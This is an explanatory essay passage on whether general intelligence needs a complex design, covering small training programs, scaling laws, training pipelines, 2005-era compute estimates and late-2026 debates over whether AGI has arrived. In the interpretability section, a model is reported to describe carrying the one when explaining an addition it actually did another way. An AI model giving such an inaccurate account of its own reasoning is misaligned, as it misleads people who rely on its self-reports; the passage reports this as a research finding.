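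## Language models: how simple was the design that worked?

Large language models, which reached a wide public in the early 2020s, gave researchers a successful general-purpose system to study, which the AGI-09 respondents lacked. Whether or not these models count as AGI, they are the most general machines anyone has built, so how they were built is the best evidence so far on whether general intelligence needs a complicated design.

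### A language model in 200 lines

The basic method fits in a short program. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the AI company OpenAI, published a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model without add-on libraries. In *microgpt*, he explains each part and says that everything else in larger systems "is just efficiency".

The program learns from a list of about 32,000 first names. It treats each letter as a token, the unit of text that a model reads and predicts. An extra token marks where a name starts and ends, which makes 27 in all. To predict what follows "emm", the model goes through these steps:

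1. It looks up a list of 16 numbers for the latest letter and another 16 for the letter's position, and adds the two lists together.
2. It turns the result into three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the letters so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that letter's value it copies to the current position. The second "m" might pick up in this way that the last vowel was an "e".
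3. A small two-layer network processes the combined information.
4. The model gives each of the 27 tokens a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

Step 2 is called attention. Larger models repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, in layers. Google researchers introduced this arrangement, the transformer, in 2017.

The model's behavior depends on 4,192 adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Training measures how bad each prediction was with a number called the loss:

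loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A model that gives all 27 tokens the same chance has a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. The program then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. If the loss were a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, raising a by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.004, so the program would lower a slightly. It adjusts every parameter this way and moves on to the next name.

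Training on 1,000 names takes about a minute on a laptop and lowers the loss to around 2.37. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 11 letters (e^2.37) instead of 27. It can write new names, such as "karia", by picking a letter according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

The same program would learn from a file of city names or short poems, because nothing in its 200 lines is specific to names, vowels or English. Supporters of a simple path had hoped for this kind of learning program. But a model that invents names is far from general intelligence, and the program is far too slow to train a large model.

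Karpathy had released a more practical system, nanochat, in October 2025. It includes everything needed to train a small chatbot and put it on a web page. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that it has around 8,000 lines of code and can train a model capable of an almost coherent conversation with about $100 of rented computing. The line count excludes PyTorch, a large library that other people wrote and nanochat relies on.

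### From predicting text to doing work

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a model that continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Karpathy points out that the algorithm stays the same and only the documents change.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) distinguishes two common sources of scores: a second model that has learned which answers people prefer, and a check of the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests.

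OpenAI used human preferences to make its models follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) dates the next large change to OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which had learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in a row before producing each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass and take the calculation further.

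Developers also use ordinary software to turn the model into an agent. The model writes a request to search the web or run a program, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. A basic version of this loop needs little code. By mid-2026 developers were judging their best models mainly on long tasks done this way.

### Where the complexity went

The leading companies publish little about how they build their systems. The K2 Team (2026), a university group in Abu Dhabi, describes six language models in *K2-Horizon* and provides the data, code and training logs behind them. The largest ranked first or second on most agent and coding tests against four other open models released around the same time, though it is not the best model in the world.

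| Measure | System | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal program for training and running a model | microgpt | 200 lines |
| Complete small chatbot | nanochat | About 8,000 lines, plus libraries |
| Learned weights | Largest K2-Horizon model | 379 billion numbers, or 758 gigabytes |
| Text for pretraining | K2-Horizon family | 21.6 terabytes |
| Engineering | K2-Horizon family | 17 code repositories and 58 training runs |

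At 50 characters a line, microgpt takes up about 10,000 bytes. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 76 million times as much. Some of its weights may hold nothing useful, so the file size may overstate the finished model's complexity. But even if only a thousandth of the file mattered, that would be 758 million bytes, or about 15 million lines of code. Nobody could have written that by hand, but training set the weights automatically.

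The designed part of the model is much more uniform. Its core is a standard transformer with 61 layers, most of which contain 192 small networks called experts. For each token, a learned switch in each of those layers selects eight experts. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, selecting 16 of 896 experts.

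This somewhat resembles Minsky's society of agents, with its selectors that turn on suitable ways of thinking. But Minsky thought theorists should work out what each agent does, whereas the programmers of a transformer write one kind of expert, copy it, and let training determine how the copies differ.

The engineering around the model is complicated. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion from a more carefully chosen collection. During the second stage it increased the amount of text the model could take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. It then made five copies and used reinforcement learning to train one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. It combined their weights into one model in a few minutes, tested the result, and trained it again on demonstrations to fix the remaining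 weaknesses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process for a Chinese model, except that the combined model learns by writing answers and imitating the probabilities the specialists would have given.

Some of the stages fixed problems that other training had caused. Long training on agent tasks made two of the smaller K2-Horizon models prone to repeating themselves endlessly, so the team added a short stage to discourage loops. Training the smallest model on mathematics made its outputs lose variety, so the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding. No one could have foreseen these problems from the 200-line program alone.

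More than half of the K2 Team's code repositories prepare data. They filter web pages, rewrite mathematical solutions, and create tasks for agents. They also produced about 10 trillion tokens of artificial text for pretraining. A great deal of human judgment therefore goes into choosing the training data. This work differs from writing rules about the world, as Cyc's staff did, but it involves more than training a simple learner on raw text.

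The answer depends on what counts as the design. The learning program L can be very short, but the finished model M is enormous and the data D is larger still. People also use a lot of specialized software to shape the data. Supporters of the simple path can reasonably say that most of this software improves the results without changing the basic method, though supporters of the complex path can reply that without it, nobody has produced a system that does a day's work.

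### Why Sutton thought simple methods would win

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who developed the temporal difference learning that had impressed Legg, made the best-known argument for general methods. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviewed 70 years of AI and concluded that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

In chess, many researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning added to the search. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones in the 1970s, and neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers likewise gave up hand-designed methods for finding edges and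 shapes.

Sutton explained why researchers kept building knowledge into their systems. Doing so helps right away, and it is satisfying. A typical project is also too short for the price of computing to fall much, so researchers plan as if computing power were fixed. Goertzel reasoned this way when he argued from limited computing resources. Over a longer period, however, computing becomes vastly cheaper, and a method that cannot use the extra power stops improving.

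Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concluded that people should stop trying to write them down. He thought programmers should build only the methods that can discover such complexity. He wanted a short L because M would have to be so complicated.

In his essay, Sutton chose four fields in which general methods won and did not count the cases in which they failed, or the decades when neural networks were too weak to be useful. The methods that won also kept some built-in structure. Sutton himself noted that vision networks are designed on the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. His history supports building in less structure, but it does not show how little is enough.

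Language models also fit Sutton's lesson imperfectly. He wanted machines that discover things as people do, not machines that contain what people have already discovered. Pretraining on human text gives a model a vast number of those discoveries, even though no programmer entered them by hand.

### The laws that made bigger models predictable

A year later there was quantitative evidence. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured their loss on text. When a model had enough data and training, its loss followed a power law:

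loss ∝ 1 / N^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 1 / 2^0.076, a drop of about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and for training compute (the total number of operations used in training). Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. By contrast, the exact width and depth of the network made little difference within a wide range.

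This finding strongly supported the simple path. If intelligence depended on a delicate arrangement of parts, the network's shape should have mattered much more than its size. But the finding applied only to text prediction by variations on one architecture, and it could not show that every other ability would improve as the loss fell.

The scaling laws also let investors judge a design from an early version, which Goertzel and Voss could not offer them. A small language model is a complete system, and a developer who trains several can fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a larger one. Investors still have to guess what a lower loss is worth.

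Some details of the 2020 work were later revised. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the recommendation in 2020 was to increase model size in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, and data in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.27. With ten times as much compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each, which meant developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

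The general pattern has continued. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, published the company's pretraining losses in December 2026, shortly after OpenAI published its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan shows both companies' losses falling over time and writes that loss can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI measures its loss on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. That is like going from choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 2.1, which looks like a small change compared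 with the difference in ability.

Many small improvements have contributed to this progress. Willison (2026) reported Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years. Cheaper hardware explains part of this 600-fold drop, and better training methods from many contributors explain much of the rest. The basic program stayed short while people learned a lot about how to run it well.

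### Prediction was not quite enough

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of their models' intelligence. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it was a good candidate for one such measure. Hutter's compression prize is based on much the same idea.

Kaplan answered that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared it with an index that Anthropic uses to combine results from many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

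| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so prediction does matter. But o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored more than fifteen points higher, because it had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a different index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Companies began to emphasize reasoning and reinforcement learning at roughly that time.

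These figures count against the simplest version of the simple path, in which a machine only has to predict well. They are much weaker evidence against Sutton's version, because reinforcement learning is also a general method that improves with more computing. AIXI, too, needed both a predictor and a way to pursue reward. But people have to supply reinforcement learning with practice tasks and reliable ways to score them. When developers move from training on text to reinforcement learning, part of the complexity therefore moves from documents people have written to practice tasks that developers build.

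### The researchers who thought scaling would fail

Many AI researchers doubted that this approach would lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Mackworth led in 2005 when it had a different name, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) reported the result along with a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI.

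According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the survey's 475 respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with bodies, so the 76% may be a share of considerably fewer than 475 people. Relatively few respondents worked at the companies that were building the largest models. People at those companies knew more about recent results but also had a financial interest in optimism.

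The question covered all current approaches, though people often cite the result as a judgment on language models alone. It was about whether scaling those approaches would be enough to reach AGI, so a respondent who expected AGI within ten years could still answer "very unlikely" if they thought it would take a new idea.

Another answer bears more directly on the 2005 dispute. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic, which means they use explicit rules and logic. This is close to Goertzel's view that a mind needs built-in logic alongside other kinds of learning.

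According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel behind the report thought current systems lacked capabilities such as long-term planning, continuous learning, a structured memory of past events, an understanding of causes, and interaction with the physical world.

Progress since then has weakened some of these objections more than others, especially the one about planning. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that scores on an agent benchmark rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. Models have also solved open mathematical problems, which takes long chains of correct reasoning. Developers achieved this largely by extending methods that already existed in March 2025, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This is evidence against the majority's view but does not refute it, because developers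 also kept changing their methods as they scaled them.

The objection about continuous learning, which Voss shares, is still serious. Agent software can save notes and show them to the model later, which works well for facts and instructions. It works less well for skills, just as notes about playing the violin are a poor replacement for practice. It is still an open question whether a general intelligence must change its weights as it works or can rely on notes and regular retraining.

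Symbolic methods have returned as well, but mostly outside the model. An agent can run a calculator, a database or a program that checks proofs, and such programs also score the model's answers during training. People in the 61.8% can count this as a partial success for their view. However, the model's output determines when these tools run and how their results are used, and nobody had to build a logic into the model as Goertzel did with Novamente.

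### What researchers find inside

A short training program could in principle produce either a tidy mind or a chaotic one. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model arrived at particular answers. They approximated the network with a more readable one, whose units often correspond to recognizable ideas, and followed how one unit influenced another.

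The researchers found some clear structure in the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated units for Texas and then combined them with units for capitals to reach Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had evidently learned to combine two facts in a way that works for other states, which a table of memorized answers could not do.

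To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of units to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that the last digit must be 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The training program contained neither that method nor the one the model used.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of what the model was doing. Their successes probably overrepresent the tidy cases, because orderly mechanisms are easier to recognize. The findings suggest a mind with considerable reusable structure and many specialized shortcuts. Goertzel expected a mind with limited computing power to need roughly this combination, though he wrongly thought people would have to design the shortcuts.

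### How the positions of 2005 look now

Goertzel also worried that components from separate teams would not fit together, and the evidence on this is mixed. The K2 Team trained five specialist models separately and combined them in minutes, but this worked because all five were copies of the same pretrained model and still had most of their structure in common. Averaging the weights of five unrelated networks would produce nonsense. His worry was sound for components with different designs, and developers avoided the problem by starting from a single network.

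Voss came closer with his overall plan, a single network that learns most of what it knows. But he put animal abilities before language, while the systems that succeeded learned language first and still have trouble with physical skills that animals find easy. Text turned out to be a readily available source of knowledge about nearly everything, and a learner that starts with simulated senses cannot use it.

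Yudkowsky's 2002 theory built concepts on top of senses such as vision. Early language models had no senses and learned usable concepts from text alone. This shows that a machine can do a surprising amount without the theory's lower levels, though not that its concepts are as good as those of a person who has seen a triangle and a light bulb.

Hawkins's faith in prediction has held up well, although reinforcement learning added abilities that better prediction had not. Kurzweil's argument that the design could be small has held up better than his expectation that people would find it through detailed brain studies, which contributed little to the transformer. Assuming 50 characters a line, nanochat's own code is about 400,000 bytes, less than a hundredth of his estimate for the compressed genome, although the libraries it relies on would add a lot.

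Hutter's idea that a short program could find complicated methods by using a lot of computing looks better than it did in 2005, despite Legg's limit on what such a program can learn to predict.

Language models are good evidence against Goertzel's doubts about a simple path, if "simple" refers to the learning program and not to the data or the engineering. They provide almost no evidence about whether a complex path also exists. Nobody has given a design like Novamente comparable resources, and it might also reach general intelligence if somebody did.

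## Could a small team have done it with the computers of 2005?

A dozen people working for three to eight years would put in 36 to 96 person-years. The budgets Goertzel named in 2008 come to $4.5 million for three lean years and $100 million for a well-funded decade. Nobody knows how much work or computing Novamente would have needed, but enough is public about language models to ask whether a team of that size could have built one in 2005 if someone had told it how.

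### Small papers, large teams

Several of the main ideas came from groups smaller than Goertzel's dozen.

| Step | Named authors | Final training run |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | 3.5 days on 8 graphics chips |
| First GPT, 2018 | 4 | About a month on 8 graphics chips |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | 10 | Many small models |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | About $4.6 million |
| GPT-4, 2023 | More than 250 | About $79 million |
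| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | 3,295 | Not published |

The dollar figures are rough outside estimates from AgentWiki, a reference site. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes models that can reason, write software and take in three hours of video. Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers* gives that paper's author count.

Counting authors is a crude way to measure work. If the transformer paper took each of its eight authors a full year, it took 8 person-years, well within a small team's means. Divided among the Gemini authors, 96 person-years would be about 11 days each. Many of them probably contributed only a little, but even a tenth of a year each would total 330 person-years.

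The small groups also had help that a startup in 2005 could not get. The transformer's inventors could use Google's computers. Nvidia did not release its software for running general programs on graphics chips until 2007.

Goertzel's budgets look more realistic than his head count. The smaller one would roughly have paid for GPT-3's final training run, and the larger one for GPT-4's. But developing such models costs more than the final run. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, and that most of the rest went on hardware for experiments as well as the final run. Both comparisons also use the prices of 2020 and 2023, when a dollar bought far more computing than in 2005.

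Spending is now far above Goertzel's range. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At that rate, Goertzel's $100 million would last about a day. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports up to $828 billion for five companies.

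Much of that money pays for serving customers, and some has nothing to do with AI, so the total is far more than the cost of building one model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

### GPT-3 on the machines of 2005

For a model like GPT-3, the number of operations in training is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all:

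operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

The fastest computer of late 2005 was BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) lists it at 280.6 trillion operations a second on a standard test, using 131,072 processors. At that speed GPT-3 would have taken it

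3.14 × 10²³ / 2.806 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.12 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 35 years.

A small company might have had a hundred processors. Five billion operations a second is a reasonable estimate for each, since the Thunderbird cluster at Sandia National Laboratories averaged about 4.8 billion on each of its 8,000 processors. At that rate, a hundred processors would have needed about 20,000 years.

| Model | Operations | BlueGene/L | 100 processors |
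|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 version (125 million parameters) | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 9 days | 14 years |
| 13-billion-parameter version | 2.31 × 10²² | 2.6 years | 1,500 years |
| Full GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 35 years | 20,000 years |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 2,300 years | 1.3 million years |

These times are underestimates, because they assume that training would run as fast as the standard test, with no breakdowns or failed experiments. Even the 500 fastest computers in the world combined, which reached 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), would have needed more than four years to train GPT-3.

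The hundred-processor figure understates the computing power available to a project that started in 2005 and ran for eight years, because the team could have bought faster machines as it went. Without upgrades, the cluster would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations over the eight years. If the team kept replacing its processors and their speed doubled every 18 months, the total would rise about tenfold, to 1.3 × 10²¹. Training GPT-3 took more than 200 times that larger total.

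### Would a better algorithm have been enough?

OpenAI's methods in 2020 were not the most efficient possible, but a team would have needed methods about 2,500 times as efficient to match GPT-3 in eight years with the original hundred processors. One way to test whether better methods could have been efficient enough is to repeat the calculation, assuming the 2005 team knew everything developers have learned since 2020.

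The answer depends heavily on whose estimate of progress one uses. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the widely quoted estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 2^(78/8), or about 860, over the six and a half years from GPT-3 to the end of 2026, and the hundred processors would still need 23 years.

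Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, was a tenfold improvement each year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested 16-fold to 60-fold, though one reader objected that the result depended on a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3.

A tenfold gain every year since 2020 would compound to a gain of about 3 million times. The hundred processors could then match GPT-3 in little more than two days, using only 10¹⁷ operations. Researchers do train models with that much computing, but these are tiny networks that perform far worse than GPT-3. A rate of improvement measured on large, recent models evidently does not apply to a small computer.

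Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found a likely reason in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed newer features from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most features made little difference. They then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, a kind of network from the 1990s that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing.

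This happens when loss falls faster for one design than for the other. Suppose the old design's loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−a), where C is training compute, and the new design's in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The new design's saving then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, a run with 100,000 times as much computing gets ten times the saving. The saving can grow from year to year just because developers use the same algorithm on bigger computers, which an observer may mistake for researchers finding better algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the earlier estimates partly this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they have moved ahead of the available computing.

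At the scale of large training runs in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total saving of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. It breaks down roughly as

352 × 3.7 × 2.6

The factor of 352 comes from switching to the transformer, the 3.7 from balancing model size and data better, and the 2.6 from everything else the researchers counted. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so only the last two factors could have reduced the computing it needed, by about tenfold together. These numbers are uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from experiments thousands of times smaller. They also left out improvements in training data.

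Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much computation newer text and newer training recipes save. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 text reduced the computation needed 12-fold compared with the 2019 text, while the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold compared with the 2019 recipe. Changing both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. A hundred 2005 processors could do 10¹⁹ operations in under eight months, so these experiments are a good guide to what a small team would have gained, though they probably miss some savings that appear only in larger models.

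Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects something else to replace language models, reached a similar figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He tried to explain the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, and roughly attributed 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold to better use of particular chips, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 8-fold to better data. Only the last two would have reduced the number of operations needed in 2005, together by about 40-fold.

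| Saving applied to GPT-3 | BlueGene/L | 100 processors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 years | 20,000 years |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only) | 3.5 years | 2,000 years |
| 15-fold (Patel and Han) | 2.4 years | 1,300 years |
| 40-fold (Byrnes) | 11 months | 500 years |
| 860-fold (halving every eight months) | 15 days | 23 years |

Even with better algorithms, therefore, the small team would have fallen short, but a national laboratory might have succeeded. With the methods of 2026, BlueGene/L could plausibly have trained a model as good as GPT-3 within a few years of 2005. If the small team had kept upgrading its processors, it would have come closer than the table suggests. With Byrnes's 40-fold saving as well, it would have done about a sixth of the necessary computation by the end of 2013.

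Even GPT-3 was far from doing a person's work. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that by 2026 ten models would each have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, over 300 times as many as GPT-3 used.

Some of the savings also depend on large models that did not exist in 2005. Developers can train a small model with less computing by having it imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities and took 3% of the computing.

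### What a small team could have trained

The team could have managed a more modest goal, such as matching GPT-2. In Byrnes's account, that took three hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the run took no more than about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. BlueGene/L could have done that many in under four days, and the hundred processors in about five and a half years.

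GPT-2 could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, though it often contradicted itself. That would have astonished people in 2011, and it might have been the Sputnik-like demonstration Goertzel needed to win over investors.

But the team would have had to invent the transformer first. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues implies that matching GPT-3 with LSTMs, which existed in 2005, would have taken at least 350 times as much computing, or more than 12,000 years on BlueGene/L.

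The transformer's advantage would at least have been visible on a small computer. Epoch AI reports that the advantage was already about 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which the hundred processors could do in 17 hours. A small team that had the idea could have learned within days that it was good. But the team could not have seen how much better the design would get with a million times more computing, and that improvement was the main reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

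### Was there enough text?

The internet of 2005 probably held enough text to train GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 225 billion words at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. In August 2006 Google announced that it had counted the word sequences in just over a trillion words from public web pages.

Google was releasing the counts but not the pages, so a small team would have had to collect its own text. If each page yielded 500 useful words, the team would have needed 450 million pages. At 20,000 bytes a page, that is 9 trillion bytes, which would take about 83 days to download at 10 million bits a second. A company like Novamente would have found this inconvenient but could have afforded it.

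It would have needed much less for a model it could train. In eight years, the hundred processors could do almost exactly 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the best use of that many operations is to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, or about 15 billion words.

Good text would have been harder to find. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links that Reddit users had voted for, and Reddit opened only in June 2005. GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers later posted huge amounts of code and explanation, opened in 2008. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little room for junk, so poor text would have hurt a small team more than a rich laboratory.

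The web of 2005 also had too little text to train a model of 2026. The trillion words Google counted come to about 1.4 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model. Google had not counted every page, but the pages it left out would have been unlikely to make up a tenfold difference.

### Routes that need less computing

These calculations for language models rule out a small team training a model like GPT-3 in 2005 with any method known today, but they are much weaker evidence against a design that learns in another way. People become generally intelligent after hearing or reading far fewer words than GPT-3 was trained on, so a more efficient way to learn from language must exist.

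It is less clear that the human way needs less computing. When the November 2005 ranking came out, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that BlueGene/L was nearly three times as fast as an average human brain. That fits the lower estimates of the brain's speed, about 10¹⁴ operations a second. If those estimates are right, BlueGene/L could have simulated twenty years of growing up in about seven years. The hundred processors would have run 200 times slower than a brain and taken 4,000 years.

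A small team would therefore have needed a design much more efficient than the brain, at least by this measure. That is possible, since a pocket calculator multiplies with far less computation than a brain uses. Yudkowsky and Voss both considered the hardware of the time adequate. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to need very little computing to get from a random starting point to AGI. None of the three has shown a working example.

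Hardware is mostly no longer an excuse for the lack of a working design. A single H100 could do in about a day and a half what those hundred processors would have done in eight years. Anyone with a design that would have worked on a small company's computers in 2005 can now test it over a weekend, as long as it suits a graphics chip and does not need years of slow teaching. Few people have worked on such designs, so the lack of success is only moderate evidence against them. But it is better evidence now than it was in 2013, when a promising design could still have gone untested for lack of computing power.

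## How the forecasts compare, and how they fared

Scoring these forecasts requires deciding whether AGI now exists, and in September 2026 the people building it disagreed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said more or less that it did. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term, said it was too early to declare AGI.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Brockman was presenting GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and guessed that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a business partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

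Brockman did not commit to much. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him at the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal force as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it no longer does. Siegler concludes that Brockman was using it for marketing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

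OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Legg told the *Financial Times* that the new models could do impressive things but in his view still fell short of this definition, 凤凰网 reported. He works with a stricter definition. That month he helped launch the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The institute's directors wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

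The two companies therefore disagree by a few years at most. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also describes a test Hassabis has proposed, in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human could pass this test, so a machine that failed it could still be as generally intelligent as most people.

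Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but how much such failures matter depends on the definition of AGI. One would rule out AGI in the DeepMind Institute's sense, but a machine with such failures could still do most paid work better than people.

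### What the best models could do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

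Those tasks are largely software problems with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Its staff asked the models to design new tests for AI and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

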